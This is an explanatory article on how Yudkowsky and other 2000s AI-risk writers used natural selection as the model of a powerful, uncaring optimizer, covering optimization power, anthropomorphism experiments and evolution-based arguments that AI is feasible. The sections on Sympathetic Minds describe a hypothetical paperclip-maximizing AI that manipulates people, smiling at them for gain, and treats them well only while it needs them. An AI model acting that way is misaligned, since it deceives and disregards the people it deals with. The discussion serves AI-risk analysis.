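# Natural selection as the example of a mindless optimizer in AI risk writing of the 2000s

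## Natural selection and the writers who called it an optimizer

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common in a population. Biologists use it to explain why living things look designed though nobody designed them, such as why a fox has jaws suited to tearing and a rabbit has legs suited to running. In the 2000s, a small group of writers on the risks of artificial intelligence used natural selection as an example of something that produces intricate, working machinery without having a mind, because they thought people were picturing future AI as a kind of person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main writer in this group, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He classed natural selection as an "optimization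 process", and any powerful AI as another.

### How natural selection works

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, offspring that tend to resemble their parents, and some connection between the differences and the number of offspring that survive. Under these conditions, the spread of a variant can be calculated without reference to a goal. If one of two variants in a colony of bacteria leaves 3% more surviving offspring per generation than the other, the ratio of the first to the second grows by 3% each generation. If the first variant starts as 1 cell in 100, it will make up 99 in 100 after roughly 311 generations.

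The two variants differ in fitness, which is the expected number of surviving offspring of an organism, or of copies of a gene, relative to rivals. Fitness has little to do with health or strength. Because it is an expected number, a well-camouflaged moth crushed by a falling branch was still fit. Counting copies of genes, and not just offspring, explains some cases that would otherwise look odd. *An Alien God* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a gene that leads its bearer to give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. A brother has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so on average the gene's carriers lose one unit and gain one and a half, and the gene can spread.

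In that post, he argues mainly against the idea that someone must be doing the choosing. No "Evolution Fairy", as he puts it, looks over nature and promotes the genes that seem helpful. Rattlesnakes have rattles because snakes with slightly better ones survived more often, which made the genes for better rattles more common. Predators may have kept away, or they may have gone for the tail instead of the head. Hikers benefit from the warning too, but that doesn't explain why rattles evolved. A gene that only protected hikers would leave no extra copies of itself, so there is no reason to expect it to become common.

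A rattlesnake's rattle is an adaptation, a trait that became common because it raised fitness in past environments. Thick fur, for example, spreads where winters have reliably been cold. A gene's environment includes other genes, so a gene that works only alongside a second gene brings no steady advantage until the second is common. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an academic collection on threats to humanity. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and each is independently present in half the population, only 1 organism in 1,024 has all ten.

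*The Wonder of Evolution* (Yudkowsky, 2007) sketches how an organ with many interdependent parts usually evolves piece by piece. Gene A is slightly useful by itself and spreads through the whole population. Gene B, which is useful only where A is present, now has a steady advantage and spreads as well. Then a modified version of A arises that depends on B, followed by a gene C that depends on both. Eventually the organ fails if any one part is removed, although no step required several parts to appear at once.

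His real-life example is DNA, which stores hereditary information, and the cell's ribosomes, which use that information to make proteins. Neither is useful without the other. But a related molecule, RNA, can both store information and drive chemical reactions, though rather badly, and it almost certainly came first.

### From Paley's watch to the blind watchmaker

People noticed the appearance of design long before they had this explanation for it. The English clergyman William Paley based an argument for God on it in *Natural Theology* (1802). As Sharlow summarises it in *Argument from Design*, a person who finds a pocket watch in a field can safely assume that somebody made it, and Paley inferred a creator from the order of living things in the same way. He was especially sure that chance could not have produced that order. *On Attempts to Salvage Paley's Argument from Design* faults him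 for treating chance and design as mutually exclusive at every level, when an intelligent being can use random processes to reach its goals.

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) offered an explanation other than the two Paley had considered, chance and design. Variation arises without regard to what an organism needs, but which variants persist is not a matter of chance, and over many generations this process can produce complex, well-adapted organisms without a designer. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky sides with the theologians who inferred a creator over the people who thought that straw and dirty shirts spontaneously generated mice, because the theologians had at least seen that something other than luck must account for a mouse.

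Some of Darwin's successors still thought in terms of a watchmaker. According to Yudkowsky, many early biologists predicted what evolution would do by asking what they would do in its place, and the field began to clear out the resulting nonsense only in the late 1960s. He credits the American biologist George Williams, whose *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) criticized, among other things, explaining traits by the good of the group. Richard Dawkins brought the corrected view to a wide public in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Its title is a direct reply to Paley, meaning that the maker of living things cannot see ahead.

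Dawkins also observed in that book that there are vastly more ways to be dead than alive. Yudkowsky (2008) began *Optimization*, his fullest explanation of what he meant by the word, with this remark.

### Small targets in a large space

If nearly every possible arrangement of matter is dead, a living thing is a very small target, and its existence needs explaining. Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" to mean anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, whether or not it has a mind. His usual example is a car. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that randomly jumbling a car's parts, or its atoms, will almost certainly not produce a car, or even a wheeled cart. Relative to the wish to travel, then, a car is an extremely improbable object, and the power of an optimization process is its ability to produce such objects.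 The space can also consist of possible futures instead of designs, as when a chess player searches a great many legal moves for the few that win.

In *Optimization* the car is a Toyota Corolla of about 10^29 atoms, and Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure the power of whatever produced it. Rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences in question. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and compare that count with the total:

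power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A process that can hit a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits of optimization power, since 2 to the 20th power is slightly more than a million. By this measure the Corolla is highly optimized but not optimal, because some arrangements of the same atoms would make a faster and safer car. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do this count exactly outside small, formal problems, and he offers the formula as an ideal for rougher judgements to approximate.

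The concept of an optimizer is useful for prediction. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict with confidence that they will reach the airport, even though he cannot predict any of the turns. Natural selection allows similar predictions. Its target is more efficient replication, so a biologist who knows nothing about the mutations that produced a rattlesnake's rattle can still predict that the rattle is useful to the snake.

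Calling evolution an optimizer is an approximation, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Neither evolution nor a human being has a consistent utility function, meaning a single fixed scoring of outcomes that fits all its results or choices. Evolution can even go in circles, with gene variant A displacing B, B displacing C, and C displacing A. He concedes that it makes no sense to describe a population's movement through such a cycle as optimization.

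A commenter on *Optimization* raised the more general worry that any behaviour can be explained as optimizing something, given enough freedom in choosing which preferences to ascribe. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that ascribing preferences is useful only if it makes events easier to predict. Natural selection meets this standard fairly well when the environment is stable and each variant's fitness depends little on the other variants. When those conditions fail, calling natural selection an optimizer overstates what it does.

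Yudkowsky chose the term "optimization process" over "intelligence" largely to avoid anthropomorphism, the habit of predicting a nonhuman process by asking what a human would do in its place. He thought the word "intelligence" led people to do this before they knew anything about the machine. In the chapter he describes a map on which all human minds fit in one tiny circle, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. Both circles lie within the space of possible minds, which lies within the still larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the space of minds. He told one reader that he preferred "optimization process" to "optimizer" partly so that the term would cover natural selection.

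### The texts, and the AI their author had in mind

The vocabulary took some years to settle. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design study that the Singularity Institute launched on 15 June 2001, already traced human motives to evolution, and one of its headings reads "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits human beings and does not harm them. The study also describes a thermostat that steers a room towards the enormous number of physical states a person would call 73 degrees, a forerunner of the later concept of an optimizer.

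By May 2004 the new term, "optimization process", was in use. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what goal to give a superintelligent machine, Yudkowsky (2004) apologised for still writing "Artificial Intelligence" when "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

Yudkowsky had drafted his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", by 2006, two years before Oxford University Press published it. In *Two draft papers*, an email to several futurist mailing lists on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) announced the chapter as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 study. In the draft of 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that, as far as he could tell, the subject had no major works for him to cite.

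Most of the blog posts appeared between draft and publication, on *Overcoming Bias*, which Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. A run of posts on evolution began on 2 November 2007 with *The Wonder of Evolution* and *An Alien God*. *An Alien God* argues that a process can have great power to design without any kindness. Other posts that month covered the speed of selection, group selection, and the difference between what organisms pursue and what selection rewarded. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* appeared on 23 June 2008 as "Optimization and the Singularity", and *Optimization* followed in September.

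Nearly all of this writing is about AI that programmers design by hand, writing its workings and goals, and that then rewrites its own code. The default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* is a single "seed" AI that its makers design to improve itself. The June 2008 post likewise refers to people who want to design an intelligence that can redesign itself, down to the machine code.

Yudkowsky knew of other routes and distrusted them. In 2001 he thought evolving a diverse population of AIs would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he put directed evolution on a list of ways to wipe out the human species because, he argued, such a process does not stay aimed at a fixed target. In the chapter he compared the early enthusiasm for neural networks (webs of simple units with automatically adjusted settings) to alchemy.

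Natural selection produced humans by keeping chance mutations that happened to work, and Yudkowsky warns in the chapter that AI might come about through a similar accumulation of working algorithms, with no researcher deeply understanding the combined system. He adds that the faster computers become, the less understanding anyone needs to build an AI, and he gives natural selection as the extreme case, with enormous brute force and no understanding. This warning describes today's leading systems better than the chapter's main scenario of a self-rewriting program does, because they are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out their workings.

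### Three comparisons between AI and evolution

"AI is like evolution" can mean several things, and writers easily switch between them. The AI may stand for natural selection itself. Both are then optimization processes, and evolution shows what such a process can be like without a mind. Or the AI may stand for an organism that selection produced, such as a fox or a human being. The programmers or the training procedure then take the place of selection, and the question becomes how closely the product matches the aims of whatever made it.

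In the remaining comparison, AI systems form a population on which selection acts, as people or other machines copy some systems and drop others. An early example of reasoning about populations is *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argues that even if the rise of intelligent life from simple replicators was close to inevitable, that gives no strong grounds for thinking the good trend will continue.

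Natural selection has no foresight, and this supports different conclusions depending on what AI is compared with. If AI is compared with selection itself, the likeness fails here, because the AI that these writers feared would plan ahead. If AI is compared with an organism, selection's lack of foresight offers no reassurance. Selection cannot plan, yet it produced human beings, who can, so a training procedure that cannot plan might also produce a planner. In a population of AIs, the lack of foresight is itself the worry, because every system may plan well while nobody chooses the direction in which the population is drifting.

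Selection rewards copying, but what that implies about AI also depends on the comparison. If AI is compared to selection itself, the example shows only that an optimization process can have a target no human would have picked. It does not show whether an AI will want to copy itself. If AI is compared to an organism, the answer depends on what its makers rewarded. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* attributes the human tendency to abuse power to evolution and suggests that an AI with a different origin might lack it. Comparing AIs to an evolving population nearly reverses that conclusion. Variants that leave more copies will become more common whatever their designers intended, so if a tendency to abuse power helps a system spread, selection among AIs could bring it back even after careful design had left it out.

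## The view that natural selection shows power without kindness

When Yudkowsky compares AI with natural selection itself, his main point is that a process can be an extremely powerful designer without caring about anyone. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, but nothing in the process cares about the animals that have them. So a superhuman AI's capability is not enough reason to expect it to treat people well.

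*An Alien God* gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts, as Paley did, with the apparent purposes in living things, and then turns to what sort of designer would have had those purposes.

### Conflict and cruelty

Foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look well designed to escape foxes. If one designer made both, it was working against itself. Nobody designing a toaster, Yudkowsky points out, would include one part to get electricity to the coils and another part to stop it. He jokes that a crowd of rival gods would fit the evidence better than one benevolent God. (A reader replied that David Hume had already suggested this in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, though not with an entirely straight face.)

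Natural selection explains the conflict without gods, because each reproducing population has its own process of evolution and no single process runs the whole ecosystem. Genes that make foxes better hunters become more common among foxes, and genes that make rabbits better at escaping become more common among rabbits, regardless of the harm to the other species.

Some readers objected to the toaster example because a real toaster has a latch that holds the contact closed and a thermostatic switch that releases it. Yudkowsky answered that these parts aren't in conflict, since the power circuit doesn't reroute the current when the latch opens. Another reader mentioned the American system of government, whose founders deliberately set its branches against one another. That is a better counterexample, and it means that conflict alone can't rule out a single designer with a sensible plan. But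 the argument about kindness depends much more on nature's cruelty than on its conflicts, because checks and balances give a designer no reason to let an animal die in pain that serves no purpose.

Ichneumon wasps sting caterpillars to paralyse them, and the wasps' larvae then eat the caterpillars alive. Darwin wrote that he could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created such animals. Yudkowsky adds the case of old elephants, which starve to death after their last set of teeth falls out. He argues that removing the suffering would have little or no effect on reproduction in either case. The wasp could anaesthetize its prey as well as paralysing it. The elephant isn't going to reproduce again, so a quick or painless death would not change how many copies of its genes it leaves.

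Natural selection favors a kindness only if it leaves more copies of the genes responsible for it, so doing no harm to reproduction isn't enough. A 3% advantage is enough for a variant to take over a bacterial colony, but a gene that eased an elephant's last weeks would have an advantage of 0%, and its frequency would change only at random. Pain relief that switched on at the right moment would probably need several genes working together, and selection reliably assembles such a system only when each addition brings some reproductive benefit.

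Both examples are open to doubt. Caterpillars may not feel pain, so the wasp may be less cruel than it looks. An old elephant may still help younger relatives survive, so the timing of its death could affect the spread of its genes. Neither doubt weakens the view much, because other cases are easy to find. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, a dialogue from July 2008, Yudkowsky mentions a dying gazelle that feels everything although its pain can no longer affect its reproduction.

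### Nobody to persuade

Yudkowsky writes that someone appealing to a human designer on behalf of elephants would be in an excellent position to negotiate, because the designer could grant a great mercy with hardly any sacrifice. But with natural selection, he writes, "There's no one to argue with." The appeal could work only if someone were looking for what is best for elephants and someone else approved any proposal that did no harm to reproduction, and natural selection involves no such people. Genes that replicate more often become more common, which he compares to water flowing downhill.

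He thinks people overlook this because they often decide what they want first and look for a justification afterwards. An employee may present a favourite plan as what the boss was hoping for. Amateur biologists do something similar when they think of a kind design and then find reasons why it would help an animal reproduce. The reasons may sound plausible, but selection doesn't start from a wish for kind designs, so it has no tendency to arrive at the ones a clever person could argue for.

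The post's title comes from its ending, in which Yudkowsky allows that natural selection has several of God's traditional attributes. It has no body, is present everywhere in nature and is billions of years old. But it has no mind or benevolence, and he likens it to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he adds that selection doesn't hate anyone either, and that it won't leave anyone alone. By analogy, an AI could be dangerous without bearing people any ill will.

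Yudkowsky's January 2009 post *Sympathetic Minds* applies this view to AI. He imagines a paperclip maximizer, an AI that always chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It treats people as machines with levers, and it will smile at them if that gets it more paperclips. He suggests that readers who find such an agent hard to imagine think of natural selection, which doesn't anaesthetize dying animals.

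The comparison is imperfect because a capable AI could understand a plea for mercy and natural selection can't. Understanding the plea wouldn't by itself give the AI a reason to grant it, but people might be able to bargain with an AI, which elephants can't do with natural selection. Yudkowsky allows that unsympathetic aliens might trade with humans, and might keep treaties out of a calculated fear of reprisal. An AI could behave well toward people for similar reasons, but only while it still needed them.

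### Minds as one region of a larger space

Yudkowsky's map of possible minds bears on the objection that an AI would differ from evolution because it would be a mind. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which he posted in June 2008, has a more detailed version of the map than the chapter. Human beings are a small dot. Around the dot is a region for minds that may be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognize as people, and around that is a region for whatever such minds might grow into. Most of the map lies outside both regions, and the stranger possible AIs belong there. Natural selection is again outside the minds, this time at the very bottom of the larger space of optimization processes, in the form it had in some tidal pool when things only mutated, replicated and sometimes died.

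Human minds span only a small part of the range of possible minds because of how natural selection works. Machinery that depends on many genes works reliably only if nearly everyone has those genes, so the members of a sexually reproducing species share almost all their complicated parts. Some parts are shared far more widely. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that makes the cell's fuel, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, because so many other genes depend on it that a change would break something. AI designs don't have to inherit any of these parts, and Yudkowsky writes that two such designs might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia.

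He then considers only the minds that a trillion bits or less can specify. There are about 2 to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has just as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do. This advice applies to both "every sufficiently intelligent mind is kind" and "no artificial mind will be kind".

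Phil Goetz, a reader, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought the ATP synthase argument was invalid. He pointed out that every English document contains the word "the", and that this doesn't make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu. Living things might likewise share their building blocks and still differ enormously in what they build. Another reader asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind. Yudkowsky counted human brains as minds but not evolution, and was undecided about AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The reader suspected that Yudkowsky was relying only on intuition to decide what counted, and suggested dropping the word "mind".

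Treating natural selection as something other than a mind weakens it as evidence about minds, because an unkind process that isn't a mind can't refute the claim that all powerful minds are kind. Only an unkind mind could refute it, and human beings are a better source of examples than evolution. Yudkowsky suggests in a comment on *Sympathetic Minds* that human sociopaths have empathy without sympathy, meaning that they can work out what others feel without sharing the feeling. If so, even a human brain can combine understanding with a lack of concern. Natural selection is a much more extreme case, since it produces intricate designs with neither understanding nor concern.

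### An experiment with God and a supercomputer

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation for why people misjudge nonhuman minds. Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was another human, so imagining oneself in its place worked well. The chapter shows how this can fail with the example of old science fiction magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never reasoned that giant insects desire human women. He found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that an alien would notice too. If challenged, he might argue that the alien would soon realize how much nicer soft skin is than a hard shell, but this only adds steps to reach the same human conclusion.

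The chapter cites experimental evidence from Barrett and Keil (1996). *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* studied how students at Cornell University think about God by comparing a questionnaire with a memory test. On the questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God can do several mental tasks at once, and none said that God is in only one place at a time.

For the memory test, the students listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, and God soon pushes a rock aside to free him. The students then heard statements and had about two seconds to mark whether each had been in the story. Forty-four statements were about basic facts. The correct answer to the other 22 was no, because they gave God some human limitation that the stories hadn't mentioned, for instance that God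 had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy.

The students were right about 86.2% of the basic facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God, which is worse than guessing. Most of the time, they wrongly remembered a God who had to finish one job before starting the next, or who couldn't hear two birds over the noise of a jet.

Another 15 students heard almost the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer of the year 4093. Barrett and Keil described it to them twice. It consisted of microscopic sensors and effectors covering every square centimetre of the earth, had no central processor, and could do many things in many places at once. In a quiz on this description, only one student made a mistake, and the experimenter corrected it. But on the stories, the students got 49.1% of the statements about Uncomp right, compared with 81.5% of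 the basic facts. Some remembered Uncomp as moving, although they had just learned that its parts don't move.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as humanlike, though a little less so than God. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. The students first heard of Uncomp that day, and Barrett and Keil tested whether they understood the description, not what they believed. The students may have fallen back on a humanlike picture because the description was new and complicated, which Barrett and Keil themselves consider a likely explanation.

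A follow-up study makes it more plausible. This time the students had the printed stories in front of them, and one group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings with powers like God's, whose descriptions they could consult at any time. Their accuracy on statements about the beings was on average 92.5% of their accuracy on basic facts. For students who read about God, the figure was 62.2%, and telling a separate group to think of God as radically different from a human didn't help. So the habit is strong, but people can largely avoid it when they have an exact description to check against. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to practise on evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics.

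The wording of the stories may also have contributed. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, points out that in the river story God helps the boy "though" he is answering another prayer far away. A competent reader infers from "though" that doing both is hard, which would be true only for someone with one location and limited time. Westh proposed rerunning the experiment without such cues, and expected the effect to shrink but not vanish. Barrett and Keil have some evidence that students added humanlike details themselves. When 13 new students retold four of the stories, half of the 52 retellings contained humanlike details that weren't in the original, and only two contained details that made God less human. But these students worked from the same wording, so their retellings don't settle Westh's objection. Heiphetz and Lane (2016), in a review of later research, report a similar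 general pattern in which adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but do so far less in their implicit responses.

Barrett and Keil tested bodily and attentional limits, such as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. The larger gap between their experiment and the worry about AI is that they didn't test whether people assume that a nonhuman agent has human motives. They couldn't have tested this with Uncomp, because they described it as a computer that the United Nations had built to do good and had given programs for ethics and emotions. *Attributes of God* (2016) comes closer. It found that people ascribe human psychological properties to God more readily than bodily ones. If people think about computers in the same way, they would ascribe a human mind to an AI even more readily than a human body. But the study was about God, and it didn't test whether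 people also assume that a machine is kind.

### From possible to likely

A single powerful but unkind optimizer refutes the claim that powerful optimizers are always kind. It doesn't show how common unkind ones are, or whether the AI people build will be unkind.

Yudkowsky warned against a closely related mistake, which the chapter calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, without asking whether it would want to build them. One of his examples of the fallacy is the argument that we shouldn't build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. By his own standards, then, the example of the starving elephants is not enough to predict disaster.

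The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this gap in an essay on what he calls "deep atheism", a mistrust of God that extends to nature and bare intelligence. He sees the wasps and elephants as part of the case for it. But he notes, crediting Kaj Sotala, that vigilance uses up resources. He argues that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify using them, and that one has to consider how probable the danger is and weigh the benefits of vigilance against the resources it takes. Evidence can also favour trust, since someone who looks carefully at their parents or their institutions may find that they are reliable.

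Even if kind minds are a tiny part of the vast space of possible minds, an AI is not necessarily unlikely to be kind, because builders don't pick designs at random. Yudkowsky explains this with the example of computer chips. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs that they understand. The size of the space is therefore a reason for concern only to the extent that builders don't understand the designs they choose.

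A better argument that the danger is likely, and not just possible, starts from why natural selection is unkind. Optimization processes tend to bring about what their target includes and whatever helps to reach it. A painless death for elephants is neither, so it doesn't happen, even though it wouldn't reduce their fitness. Similarly, an AI whose goal leaves out human welfare would treat people well when that was useful and otherwise only by accident. This argument is stronger than the bare example because it gives a mechanism that doesn't depend on anything peculiar to genes. But how likely the danger is depends on how often an AI's goal would leave out human welfare, and natural selection is no guide to that.

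### Love and sympathy

Natural selection also produced parents who love their children and people who die for their friends. Evolution therefore seems to be a reason for some hope as well as a warning, since it shows that an uncaring process can create minds that care. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* is a dialogue about this objection. One speaker is amazed that humans are so much nicer than the process that made them. The other explains that children share their mother's genes, and that among hunter-gatherers the most formidable person was often the one with the most allies. True friends are more valuable than fair-weather ones, so a capacity for real devotion could spread.

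The second speaker also denies that there is a coincidence to explain. Human values are by-products of selection for something else, and people use those same values to judge how well they turned out, so naturally they approve. This explains the apparent coincidence but doesn't answer the objection. People worried about AI want it to care about humans, and selection did produce minds that care about humans, and even about elephants. If AI is compared to an organism instead of to selection, the evidence from evolution is mixed.

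Yudkowsky's better reply is that human sympathy evolved in a particular way, which an AI need not share. According to *Sympathetic Minds*, people predict one another by putting their own brains into a similar state, because a brain is too complicated to understand in any other way. Once people could do this, only a small further change was needed for them to hurt when someone else hurt. Selection favored that change because it led people to help relatives and allies in many kinds of situations. An AI could instead predict a person by running a separate model, keeping the results apart from its own state and clearing the model from memory afterwards. It would then have the advantages of empathy without the mechanism from which human sympathy developed.

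Yudkowsky thinks a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have sympathy. He also says that human sympathy isn't entirely dependable, since people can switch it off for their enemies. His argument fits hand-designed AI best, because programmers can keep the workings of one program separate from those of another. It is less clear what to expect of an AI that learns by imitating people, since it might pick up some of their concern for others too.

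### Builders who want kindness

The most serious difficulty with treating evolution as a forecast of AI is that people who build AI generally want it to be kind, or at least harmless, whereas nobody was trying to get kindness out of natural selection.

Yudkowsky accepts the difference. In the chapter he describes the task as choosing a particular optimization process that people can legitimately say will have good effects. He also rejects the view that Friendly AI is impossible, partly because humans are optimization processes too and some of them are nice. He replies that wanting a result doesn't produce it. An alchemist has an obvious reason to want gold, but wanting it gives no reason why a particular sequence of reagents should turn lead into gold instead of gold into lead.

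The chapter distinguishes two ways well-meaning builders could fail. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it is the wrong thing and helps nobody. Adding human sympathy to the design wouldn't be a simple remedy. In a comment on *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky says it would have to be exactly the right kind of sympathy, directed at beings who work very differently from the AI. He regards it as only one way to make an AI friendly, and not the most reliable.

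Again, these replies show only that good intentions can fail. How often they fail depends on things evolution can't illustrate, such as how well builders can tell what their system is optimizing for and whether they find their mistakes in time to correct them.

In the chapter's draft, Yudkowsky (2006) also warns readers against inventing arguments that a "fully generic" optimizer would be friendly. He has in mind the early biologists who expected natural selection to have kind results, such as predators that restrain their breeding so that prey do not run out. They started with a pleasant outcome and then looked for a mechanism that might produce it, and their predictions were wrong. Someone who starts by hoping that AI will be kind, and then looks for arguments, is reasoning the same way.

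This is good advice about an optimizer when nobody knows anything about it except that it is powerful. It applies equally to arguments that such an optimizer would be hostile, and the chapter dismisses the prediction that "AIs will attack humans with marching robot armies" along with the prediction that they will cure cancer. But the warning has much less force against predictions based on knowledge of how a particular AI was developed. If its developers consistently rewarded considerate behaviour, for instance, that is relevant evidence, though we would still need to find out what the rewards actually produced.

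## The view that engineers will outdo a blind process

Another argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence too, perhaps well beyond the human level. Yudkowsky added that an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the optimizing, whereas selection almost never improves its own procedure. He also argued that AI's abilities might jump, because steady selection on human ancestors led to a sudden gain in practical power.

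### If evolution managed it

By 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing that the intelligent animals evolution has produced should give us confidence that we can soon build thinking machines. He compared them to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out formally in 2010. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do this, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

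The "if" step is the doubtful one, and it rests on comparing engineers with selection. Engineers work faster. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The brain also seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran through about two billion steps a second. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men argued in 2008 about the speed of AI progress. In a comment included there, Yudkowsky guesses that a desktop computer of that year could run a mind roughly as capable as a human one, though he admits that he has no real numbers to support this.

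In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Engineers might rerun evolution on computers, copying programs with variations and keeping the ones that do best on tests of intelligence. Or they might use quite different methods, with evolution serving only as evidence that the problem isn't extremely hard.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and the total is multiplied by ten to include other animals, there are 10^25 neurons. To simulate them over a billion years of evolution and finish within a year, a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. (Their own figures for the simplest models give a low end nearer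 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate another century would not close the gap.

A well-designed search could need far less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that are reliably fatal. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, in simple artificial worlds. But Shulman and Bostrom write that no one knows whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the argument might need as many as 30. They doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

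The other version doesn't require the calculation, but it assumes that what was feasible for evolution isn't extremely difficult for engineers. Support for that assumption has to come from outside biology, for instance from a record of clever new methods in AI. Someone with enough confidence in AI researchers wouldn't need the example of evolution.

### Why observers always find intelligence

Both versions also assume that human intelligence wasn't exceedingly hard for evolution to produce. Its evolution on Earth doesn't establish this. Even if intelligence arose on only 1 in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, anyone who existed to ask about it would find that it had evolved on their own planet.

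Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so you should now consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see your room number, so the two effects cancel and you consider heads and tails equally likely.

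If we accept the Self-Indication Assumption, the objection to the argument from evolution almost disappears, because there are far more observers like us if intelligence evolves easily. Someone who started out undecided should then consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as the lucky-planet scenario, and even very strong evidence to the contrary would hardly matter. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some people will object to settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence.

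Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we can't infer from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look for evidence that observers wouldn't be bound to find. Intelligence in animals outside our own line of descent is evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows became clever separately from us too, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec gave great weight to such cases. They suggest that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't exceptionally hard. But nervous systems evolved only once and may have been a fluke, and an octopus's kind of brain may be a poor starting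 point for anything cleverer.

The timing of evolution is another clue. Hanson had earlier compared it to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only from the people who succeed. Those people will have opened every lock in a fraction of the hour, even one that would normally take a million years, and the time they have left will be about as long as they spent on each hard lock. Earth probably has about a billion years of habitability left, so our ancestors can't have passed through very many steps that would normally take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the Earth-like planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The same reasoning makes it very likely that at most one of the steps came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

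However, a single step can be arbitrarily improbable, so the data don't rule out extreme difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection weakens the argument, but not severely. The objection has no force under the Self-Indication Assumption, and the argument keeps moderate support under the Self-Sampling Assumption, mainly for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that matters most to AI designers. This evidence supports the view that human-level AI is feasible, but it gives hardly any guidance on when people will build it.

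### A procedure that selection rarely changes

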